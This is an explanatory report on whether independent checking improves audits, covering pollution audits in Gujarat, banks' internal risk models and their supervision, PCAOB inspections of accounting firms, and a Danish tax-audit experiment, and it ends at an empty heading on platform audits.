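Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants that still hired their own auditors. They did not warn those auditors, so the comparison shows how the old system worked when nobody expected a check.

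### How the readings changed

The limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit and that 73 percent had readings between 75 and 100 percent of it. Backchecks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

If plants had been aiming just below the limit to save money on further cleanup, the backchecks would have shown the same cluster. Auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so some plants may have cut their pollution for the audit and let it rise again before the college arrived. That could explain part of the gap, but not why the backchecks found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure just inside the limit cost an auditor less than measuring and documenting a very low one.

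The table compares auditors' readings with backchecks under both systems. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they are sums of regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Plant hired the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants, within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Particles, just inside the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
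| Particles, just inside the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced that to about 5 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far too many particle readings just inside the limit.

### The same auditor under two sets of rules

Any certified auditor of this type could apply to work under the new rules. The more careful ones might have been keener to do so, in which case the plants would have received better audits simply because they had better auditors. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second.

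Within the same audit firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired the firm directly. The firms were evidently able to take readings their clients would not like, and they did so much more often when the client could not replace them. A general desire to impress the researchers cannot explain the difference, since it would have affected a firm's work for all its clients.

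Comparing each firm's readings with backchecks gives a less certain result, because far fewer readings were backchecked. The new rules still appeared to remove about half of the under-reporting, but there was a 12 percent probability of seeing an effect that large by chance.

Stricter qualifications for auditors would probably have achieved little in Gujarat. The state already had certification and mandatory rotation, two common remedies for weak auditing, and the same certified firms produced both the false readings and the more accurate ones.

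### Cleaner water at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in wastewater pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, J-PAL, reports the overall reduction as 28 percent.

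A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influence these figures. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the overall effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which may have been chance. This is consistent with a real fall in pollution, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest fifth of the distribution. For organic pollution in wastewater, the limit was 30 milligrams per liter, and backchecks averaged 191 at plants without further treatment downstream. A plant that cut its discharge from 400 milligrams to 300 would have improved by about half a standard deviation but still been at ten times the limit.

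The way the board punished violations explains why a plant might stop there. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. A moderately dirty plant therefore had little reason to fear an honest audit report. This explanation is plausible but indirect, because the evidence comes from the board's response to inspections, not audits.

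The new rules also had no noticeable effect on whether plants filed audits. In each of the two years, about 30 percent of plants under those rules filed no audit, much the same as in the comparison group, although the official penalty was closure. Some of these plants had shut down, and others had changed products or insisted that the mandate did not apply to them. The board had no definitive list of the plants covered by the mandate. Duflo and colleagues also saw signs that especially dirty plants in the comparison group avoided filing, so the worst polluters may have been missing from the audit record.

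The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because the estimated harm from each unit of pollution may not apply to Gujarat.

### How much was due to checking?

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of each change, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes together. Testing them separately would have required many more plants.

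Duflo and colleagues expected the effects of the changes to depend on one another. Without backchecks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass it back to their clients. Backchecks alone would leave auditors competing for clients who wanted lenient reports. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee was too low to pay for laboratory work.

Auditors seem to have become more honest when one component of the reform, the accuracy bonus, tied their pay to accuracy. Pollution readings in their reports had been falling at plants under the new rules, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began in 2010, the reported readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. But the researchers did not randomize the bonus, and at about the same time they drew new assignments for the year and showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings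 had been. Either change could have contributed to the jump.

Checking may also work while the client still hires the auditor. In the last season of audits, the colleges began surprise backchecks at plants under the old system. Audit firms that had recently had a client backchecked then reported more accurately at old-system plants. Their reports for plants under the new rules, where they already expected checks, did not improve. This is the closest the study comes to isolating the effect of detection, but the evidence is tentative because the backchecks at old-system plants started so late and the researchers did not choose them entirely at random.

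Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of other industries that fit these results. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

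Not every auditor who depends on clients has the same incentive to lie. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Reputation may matter more in a market with a few large auditors, although the researchers point out that recent American experience gives little reason to rely on reputation without oversight. They also suggest making random assignments longer where an auditor needs months to understand a client's business.

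### Doubling the number of inspections

If the board simply lacked information, sending more inspectors might have worked as well as fixing the audits. The same four researchers tested this at the same time by working with the board to double the inspection rate at a random group of plants (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They required the extra visits to be random, so inspectors could not target plants they suspected.

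The study had 480 plants with extra inspections and 480 without, and it included all 473 plants from the audit experiment. The year before, the average plant had received about 1.2 inspections. Even at twice that rate, inspectors would be absent from a plant on nearly every day of the year.

Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers' *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) compares plants with and without extra inspections, among those that had not also received a reminder letter about emission limits. Average pollution was 0.016 standard deviations lower at the plants with extra inspections, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the share of readings within the limit was 2.5 percentage points higher. The letter made no clear difference either, as with the letters to Norwegian firms in Telle's experiment.

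The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections belonged to the experiment, and they responded similarly to similar findings, so they had not simply ignored the extra reports. But the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves, and the board reserved severe punishment for extreme violators.

Duflo and colleagues estimated the value of inspectors' judgment by modeling a regulator that has some idea which plants are dirty. In the model, half of the plants receive less than one discretionary inspection a year, while the plants that look dirtiest may receive ten. Targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

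That ratio comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model's assumptions, but a simple example shows how it could arise. If five of 100 plants are extreme violators, 20 random visits will find one of them on average, whereas visiting 20 suspected plants that include three of the five will find three.

Inspectors' judgment was useful but could not replace data. Duflo and colleagues also concluded that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

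### Why honest audits seem to have achieved more

The audit reform reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, while the extra inspections barely reduced it. But the margins of error overlap and the experiments covered different mixes of plants, so these two figures alone are not enough to conclude that reforming audits works better than adding inspections.

There are still good reasons why it might. An auditor was supposed to visit every covered plant three times a year, so honest audits could expose an extreme polluter that inspectors had not suspected. A random backcheck can also discourage false reporting at more than one plant, because an auditor has several clients. If an auditor has ten clients and each has a 20 percent chance of a backcheck, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one set of the auditor's readings will be tested. A random inspection tests only one factory,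 and in Gujarat it usually found nothing that the board would punish severely.

Better information still needs to be backed by penalties. Three of the four researchers and a colleague later studied 344 factories in Surat that already had instruments sending live readings of their particle emissions. They randomly assigned half the factories to a market where factories need tradable permits for what they emit. Those factories polluted 20 to 30 percent less than those under the ordinary rules, according to J-PAL. Both groups had the instruments, so better measurement alone cannot explain the difference. Under the permit system every additional unit of pollution had a price, whereas under the ordinary rules it was mostly the worst offenders who risked punishment.

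### Did the reform last?

The board adopted much of the package. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funded the audit experiment, reports that the board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 with random assignment, predetermined fees and rechecks by academic auditors. From March 2015, new software assigned the auditors, so neither auditors nor board officials could influence who audited which plant. Plants now paid a fixed fee for the audit.

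3ie and J-PAL do not list the accuracy bonus among the new scheme's features. If the board left the bonus out, it dropped the component with the most direct supporting evidence, although that evidence was not experimental.

Random assignment lasted at least five years. Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) summarizes an April 2020 order in which the board postponed that year's audits because of the pandemic but kept the allotment of auditors "through randomization". India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), also describes a scheme in which the board assigns the auditors each year and reviews their reports.

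India's 2018 clean air program encouraged other states to copy Gujarat's scheme, according to 3ie. The country now also has national Environment Audit Rules, which cover the certification and registration of auditors (India Briefing, *India’s Environment Audit Rules*, 2026).

It is less clear whether the audits have stayed accurate. J-PAL and 3ie both had a stake in the reform's success, and their accounts describe the rules the board adopted but give no error rates for the years since. Duflo and colleagues warned in 2013 that the effects might fade, for example if backcheckers began to collude with auditors. Plants and auditors have now had more than a decade to adapt to the new rules, compared with two years in the experiment.

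## What do banks do with risk models that supervisors struggle to check?

Large banks measure their own risk, whereas plants in Gujarat had to let an outsider measure their pollution. The banks use statistical models that one group of employees builds and another tests. Government supervisors then try to judge the result, but many of these banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) note in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*.

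US agencies give banks general guidance on testing models of every kind. The international Basel rules let approved banks use their own statistical models, called internal models, to calculate how much capital they must hold.

### US guidance on testing models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance letter SR 11-7. They asked each bank to have its models challenged by people who had not built them. These validators were supposed to examine the theory and data behind a model, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what later happened. Examiners then reviewed the validators' work instead of rebuilding each model themselves.

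In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that carries no penalty. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI or agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, because the agencies consider these technologies too new and fast-changing. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, says the agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. The guidance still covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not an AI agent that handles the applications.

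On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework called *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives its examiners some help with these excluded systems. The title, which follows a recent executive order, refers to AI. Examiners may focus more on the damage a system could do than on how advanced it is. For example, a simple program that can initiate payments might deserve more attention than a sophisticated one that only helps staff draft documents. But the framework sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so examiners have more questions to ask but no new standard to enforce.

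The OCC has also reduced routine examinations. According to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, it dropped examination requirements not set by statute, effective January 2026, and now relies more on quarterly monitoring and information from the banks.

Concern about AI may instead push supervisors toward closer scrutiny. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks.

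### How a lower estimate reduces required capital

A bank's capital is roughly its funding from shareholders, which can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do.

Under the first Basel agreement, from 1988, an ordinary company loan counted in full when calculating a bank's required capital, however risky the borrower was. The second took effect in 2007 and let approved banks estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that it will fail to meet its debts within a year. A formula converts this estimate into a risk weight, and the bank multiplies the loan by that weight to get its risk-weighted assets. Required capital is a percentage of those assets.

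In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) calculated risk weights for a typical three-year loan. The table applies them to a $100 million loan and assumes the basic Basel capital requirement of 8 percent.

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 90% | $90 million | $7.2 million |
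| 0.8% | 75% | $75 million | $6.0 million |

The lower estimate saves the bank $1.2 million of capital, about a sixth, on a loan that is exactly as risky as before.

Supervisors can observe defaults but not the probability of default. Suppose a bank lends to 100 such companies, each with a true default probability of 1.5 percent a year. If defaults are independent, there is a 56 percent chance that at most one company will default in a given year. If the true probability were 0.8 percent, that chance would be 81 percent. A year with at most one default is therefore weak evidence for the lower estimate. More borrowers and years would help, but defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so an optimistic model can look accurate for a long time.

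### German banks' estimates, with and without capital at stake

Germany's adoption of internal models let Behn and colleagues compare estimates that affected a bank's capital requirements with estimates that didn't. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, only 45 large ones applied to use internal models to set those requirements. Supervisors had to approve the models behind each loan portfolio and couldn't examine them all at once, so these banks moved their portfolios to the new system one at a time. During the transition, the same bank estimated default probabilities for loans already under the new system and for loans it hadn't yet moved.

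A company's probability of default shouldn't depend on which bank is lending to it. Yet for the same company in the same year, banks' estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when those estimates affected their capital requirements. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by about 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Losses on these loans were similar or higher, so the loans weren't safer. Banks also charged similar or higher interest rates on them, which suggests they knew about risks missing from their reported estimates.

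The estimates that affected capital were also too low compared with actual defaults. The same banks' other estimates didn't have this bias. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the affected loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. The years studied included a downturn, but the pattern appeared every year until the data ended in 2012.

Banks had to move their portfolios in order, starting with those whose models performed well and had plenty of past data. That order could have distorted the comparison, but it should have made the estimates that affected capital more accurate. The understatement was also greatest where banks had the most to gain, such as when they were short of capital.

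Banks didn't lower their default estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system, so a supervisor looking for altered figures would have found little. But in 2010, banks underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, but they think banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements. They found a larger effect where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

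The understatement was smaller for companies that had a credit rating from an outside agency, which supervisors could compare with the bank's estimate. This suggests that detection mattered, but the evidence is weak because only 0.1 percent of the companies had such a rating.

### Several banks' estimates for one borrower

Large loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide part of the money. US supervisors collect the members' risk estimates, so they can compare how different banks rate the same borrower. Plosser and Santos used reports from 15 banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimated probability of default with the median for that loan.

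One bank's risk estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, while another's averaged 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. For each percentage point lower a bank's capital ratio was, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, or about a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7 percent. The relationship was stronger for large loans and for loans to privately owned companies, about which outsiders have less information.

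Plosser and Santos found the same relationship between capital and reported risk when they followed individual banks over time, so lasting optimism about risk doesn't explain the weakly capitalized banks' lower estimates. Those banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged, so they seem to have priced loans using information they left out of their reports. The study can't show whose estimates were right, because the median estimate may also be wrong. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), also concludes that banks with less capital report lower risk.

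A newer study, *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026), found more honest disagreement. In Federal Reserve data on syndicated loans, the median gap between the highest and lowest risk estimates for the same borrower was 0.51 percentage points, or about 90 percent of the median estimate. Banks seemed to interpret the same facts differently. For transportation companies, for example, some gave profitability about four times as much weight as others did, and these differences lasted for years.

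Jin and colleagues found that estimates did not differ systematically between banks with more capital and banks with less. They attribute deviations from the banks' usual modeling mainly to information, though they can't rule out strategic reporting. The two American studies used different data and methods, so the newer one doesn't refute the older. Honest disagreement between banks doesn't explain why the German banks' estimates were lower when capital depended on them.

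Even honest disagreement makes a rule hard to enforce. If competent analysts could put a borrower's probability of default anywhere from 0.5 to 1 percent, a supervisor can't call 0.5 percent false, even with access to all the bank's files. A bank that needs capital can then choose whichever defensible method gives the lowest figure. The supervisor could look for a bank whose estimates are well below the industry median for hundreds of borrowers, since honest errors on individual loans should mostly cancel out. But this comparison would fail if all banks were too optimistic, because the median would also be too low.

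### Trading risk and a penalty that arrives late

Banks report a value at risk for their trading, which is the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators can check this far more easily than a probability of default, by counting exceptions, the days when losses exceed the reported figure. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

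*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Banks averaged a low 0.54 exceptions per quarter over the whole period, but the average rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The models were therefore least accurate during the crisis, when accuracy mattered most. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter.

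A crisis could both reduce a bank's capital and make an honestly built model fail. To separate bad luck from incentives, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the Basel rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone. A fifth moves it into the yellow zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. Because it already faces many of these consequences, it has less to lose from under-reporting again. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it, and the quality of their models is unlikely to have changed so abruptly at that point.

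The capital penalty for understating risk is mild. A bank's basic requirement is three times its reported value at risk, and the multiplier rises to four if losses exceed the reported figure ten or more times in a year. Suppose the true value at risk is $100 million, so an honest bank needs $300 million of capital. A bank that reports $75 million needs only $225 million. If its trading results follow a normal distribution, its losses will exceed the reported figure about ten times a year. That is enough to trigger the maximum multiplier, which raises its requirement to $300 million, the same as the honest bank's.

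The bank has meanwhile avoided raising $75 million, though a supervisor might also make it repair its model. Begley and colleagues compare the choice to under-report risk to Becker's account of crime and add that timing matters. Under-reporting lets a bank short of capital avoid raising more when it is most expensive, whereas the penalty may come after conditions have improved. Catching every exception may therefore do little to deter under-reporting if the penalty only cancels the benefit.

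### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades, a set of huge, complex credit positions held by its Chief Investment Office in London. Early that year, the office had exceeded its value-at-risk limit. It then adopted a new model that roughly halved the reported risk and brought it back under the limit, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

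JPMorgan's validation of its new model was weak, even though SR 11-7 was already nine months old. Reviewers approved the model with work still unfinished, and employees ran it by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. The bank revoked the model in May, but according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a revision four months later lowered the whole bank's value at risk by 20 percent.

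The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that the Senate investigators criticized the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades. JPMorgan had tried to hide losses from its regulators, so the OCC could not have learned everything from the bank's reports. But those reports revealed hundreds of breaches of the bank's risk limits, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*. OCC officials told senators that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One official agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag.

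The OCC could have investigated the limit breaches just by acting on the reports, although it would have needed independent valuations to expose the hidden losses. New York City's consumer agency similarly missed problems in bias audits that anyone could read online. A new model that lowers reported risk may be an improvement, but a supervisor has good reason to examine it immediately if it also ends a limit breach.

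### What 200 inspections found in Europe

Between 2017 and 2019, the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, worked with national supervisors to carry out 200 on-site investigations of risk models at 65 banks. The investigations covered nearly all the models for trading risk but only the most important ones for loans. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings, about 30 percent of them severe.

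The ECB estimated that the decisions resulting from its investigations would raise risk-weighted assets for the models it examined by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, banks would need about €22 billion more capital. Their average ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.71 percentage points. The ECB's supervisors concluded that banks had more risk than previously estimated (ECB press release, 2021).

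The 12 percent figure doesn't measure how much risk banks deliberately hid. It includes the effect of model changes that the ECB approved during the investigations, and the ECB attributes some of the findings to unclear rules or to differences in how national authorities had interpreted them. The investigations were also more likely to raise capital requirements than lower them, because supervisors intervened immediately when they found a bank had too little capital. Of the 253 decisions, 74 percent included at least one restriction on a model or adjustment to its results.

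Inspectors had more trouble where the rules let banks choose a method. In those cases, the ECB often asked banks to document, analyze or justify their approach better. It was more likely to order a change where the rules were specific, as with the calculation of default rates. Access to a bank's files therefore helped most when inspectors also had a clear standard to check them against.

Large companies rarely default, so banks also had few past cases from which to estimate losses on loans to them, and some used unrepresentative data. In 96 percent of the investigations into these loans, inspectors made at least one severe finding about the estimates of default or loss.

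The ECB let banks keep using their models if they fixed the problems, and about three-quarters of its orders gave them at least a year to do so. The review shows that a determined supervisor can find errors and raise capital requirements, but it had no comparison group for measuring whether banks' later estimates became more accurate. Such comparisons are easier for inspections of financial statement auditors because these began at different times in different countries.

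### Limiting the gain from an optimistic model

A regulator can also reduce the reward for misreporting without detecting it. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international capital rules, agreed on an output floor. Once fully in force, the floor keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas would give, whatever estimates the bank reports.

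Suppose all of a bank's loans are $100 million loans to companies without credit ratings, each with a standard risk weight of 100 percent. The output floor keeps the bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below $72.5 million per loan. If an accurate estimate would give $90 million, the bank can still gain by reporting an estimate that gives $75 million. But an estimate that would give $50 million lowers the figure only to $72.5 million. By underestimating risk, the bank can save at most $1.4 million of capital per loan, compared with $3.2 million if the $50 million figure counted in full.

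The floor also affects honest banks. Even if a bank's loans are safe enough to justify $50 million, it must still hold capital against $72.5 million. That weakens the reward for lending to safer companies, which was the main reason for allowing internal models. Supervisors also still have to check that the bank applies the standard formulas correctly, although this is usually easier than testing thousands of parameters.

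Behn and colleagues think simpler rules that give banks less discretion could work better when misreporting is hard to detect. The Basel Committee has moved in this direction by opposing internal models for operational risk, such as losses from fraud and system failures. It has also stopped banks from using their own estimates of losses after default for some loans that rarely default.

An audit mandate could have a similar floor if the regulator had a rough measure that didn't depend on the company's report. For example, an environmental agency could assume a minimum zinc discharge based on how much dye a factory bought, whatever its reported samples showed. This would be unfair to a factory with excellent treatment, but companies would gain less from false reports. New York's bias audits have no obvious equivalent, because regulators have no independent figure for how often an employer's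 software selects applicants from each group.

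## Do audits improve when the regulator can check them itself?

Researchers who study accounting firms can compare inspected firms with uninspected ones, because some governments let American inspectors in and others refused.

Companies listed on US stock exchanges hire and pay accounting firms to audit their accounts, much as plants in Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors. Accounting firms used to review one another's work. After several scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms instead. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

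Liu and Matsuno (2026) explain in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* that the board picks some audits at random and others because they look risky, and that the accounting firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors then read the working papers and interview the staff. If they think the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, and its reply doesn't satisfy them, the board publishes the deficiency. The company's accounts may still be correct, because inspectors check the auditor's work and don't redo the audit. At the dye works, this would be like reading the laboratory's notebook without taking a new sample.

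### Auditors the board could not inspect

The law also covers foreign accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. But China and several European countries refused for years to let the board inspect firms on their territory. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used these refusals to compare foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't.

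The inspectable auditors more often issued going-concern opinions, which warn that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two sets of auditors before inspections began, so the inspectable ones had probably not been better all along. The gap appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

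One of these measures, the frequency of going-concern opinions, is doubtful. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, compared common measures of audit quality with the deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors found. Several measures agreed with the inspectors' findings, but audits with a going-concern opinion were more likely to be deficient. An auditor may issue the warning partly to protect itself, in which case more warnings don't mean better audits. The result on earnings management doesn't depend on going-concern opinions.

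Song (2012), in *PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality*, made a similar comparison using 402 companies whose auditors the board could not inspect. These companies had higher abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that neither cash nor the normal course of business explains. Among clients of inspected auditors, these accruals fell after the inspections, but the benefits were concentrated where the board had inspected jointly with local authorities and among clients of the four largest accounting networks. Song's results therefore suggest a larger role for local regulators than Lamoreaux's do.

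The PCAOB (2022) announced that it had gained complete access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that year. Congress had already threatened to bar companies from US exchanges if the board couldn't inspect their auditors.

### How large is the effect?

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that investors responded almost 20 percent more strongly to earnings news once the board oversaw a company's auditor. An unexpectedly good profit that used to raise a share price by 1 percent would then raise it by about 1.2 percent, presumably because investors trusted the numbers more.

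Other parts of the 2002 law could also have reassured investors. But the board took three years to inspect the smaller auditors, and few other provisions were taking effect during that time. Gipper and colleagues could therefore compare companies whose auditors came under inspection at different times, and they again found a significant increase. They measured what investors believed, which may differ from how accurate the accounts were. Gipper and Leuz had worked with the PCAOB, as a research fellow and an adviser, though it didn't fund the study.

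Shroff (2020), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, estimated that after a foreign auditor received a report with no deficiencies from American inspectors, its clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 percent of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors, as one would expect if the American inspectors were supplying information that nobody else did. Lamoreaux, Mauler and Newton (2020), in *Audit regulation and cost of equity capital*, found that investors accepted a lower return from foreign companies whose countries allowed inspections.

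The 100-client threshold allows another test because it determines how often the board inspects a firm. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (Tanyi and Litt, 2016) compared clients of accounting firms above and below the threshold. Before inspections began, the two groups had similar rates of misstatement. From 2004 to 2011, clients of the annually inspected firms were significantly less likely to misstate their accounts. They were also less likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, a common sign of manipulation.

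Predictable checks seem to achieve less. Large accounting firms also inspect their own audits. In *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that the partners in charge could predict when an inspection would come and which of their audits it would cover, and that their teams concentrated their effort on that audit. American counties did something similar, with cleaner air on the days their monitors ran.

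Inspections may work partly because the board publishes what it finds. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (Hanlon and Shroff, 2022) surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, who thought auditors responded mainly to avoid public criticism and enforcement. Inspectors have an interest in seeing their own work as useful, but a study of many countries between 2000 and 2019 is consistent with their view. According to Amsterdam Business School's *Auditing the auditors*, the study found that audit quality rose after countries set up oversight boards, with some evidence that enforcement and the publication of findings contributed.

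### The board in 2026

The PCAOB has since lost some of its capacity to check audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, has replaced all but one of its members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026).

In August 2026 the board reported a sharp drop in serious deficiencies in audits by the Big Four accounting firms. It had found them in 26 percent of the audits it inspected in 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024, and 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years. The blog's author calculates that random variation would produce a drop like the Big Four's from 2024 to 2025 only once in 14,000 times.

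A lower deficiency rate can mean better audits or weaker inspections. Liu and Matsuno separate the two by writing the reported deficiency rate as

r = q × π,

where π is the chance that an audit is deficient and q is the chance that the board detects and reports a deficiency. If a quarter of audits were deficient in 2024 and the board reported 80 percent of those, the rate would be 20 percent. It would fall to 8 percent if only a tenth of audits were now deficient. It would also fall to 8 percent if the audits were as bad as before and the board reported just 32 percent of the deficiencies.

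The blog's author suspects that inspections became weaker. The earlier trend would have brought the rate down to between 14 and 17 percent, and the board did not explain this improvement, although it had published a study of the previous year's. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. The author concedes that this is speculation. The process is confidential, but a company's audit committee could ask its auditor what changed between the draft and final reports.

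The board is still changing. In June its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board also proposed no longer requiring the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was preparing to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But by November it had created five specialist units in its enforcement division, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

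### What Danish taxpayers did when the chance of an audit changed

The PCAOB studies compare auditors that also differ in other ways. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analyzed a cleaner test, an experiment by Denmark's tax authority with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

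Employers, banks and others report 95 percent of all income directly to the authority, so it doesn't have to trust taxpayers about that income. The audits found that people evaded tax on only 0.3 percent of it, but on 37 percent of the income that they alone reported, according to an earlier version of the study. Overall evasion would then be about 2 percent, and roughly seven-eighths of it would come from the 5 percent of income that nobody else reported.

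Part of this difference may reflect who chooses to be self-employed, since people weren't randomly assigned to one kind of income or the other. Auditors can also miss cash that leaves no trace, which would make the true gap larger. Still, the gap is very large, and NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) reports the conclusion that evasion is low in rich countries more because of this flow of information than because people are morally reluctant to cheat.

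The experiment showed that the chance of a check matters. Kleven and colleagues found that people whom the authority had audited reported substantially more of their own income the following year. The letters also had a significant effect, which was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit.

Letters had no clear effect on polluters in Gujarat, whose letters only reminded them of the limits, or on importers in Norway, who could expect a warning for a first violation. The Danish letters contained a specific threat that tax officials could easily carry out, and a taxpayer caught cheating would owe at least the missing tax.

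An employer that reports wages differs from a hired auditor because the worker doesn't pay for the report and can't easily choose a more lenient reporter. The employer also has its own reason to report wages, since it can usually deduct them from its taxable profit. The Danish results are therefore better evidence for collecting data from sources the company doesn't control, such as records of dye sales, than for mandating audits by firms the company pays.

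### Europe's audits of online platforms

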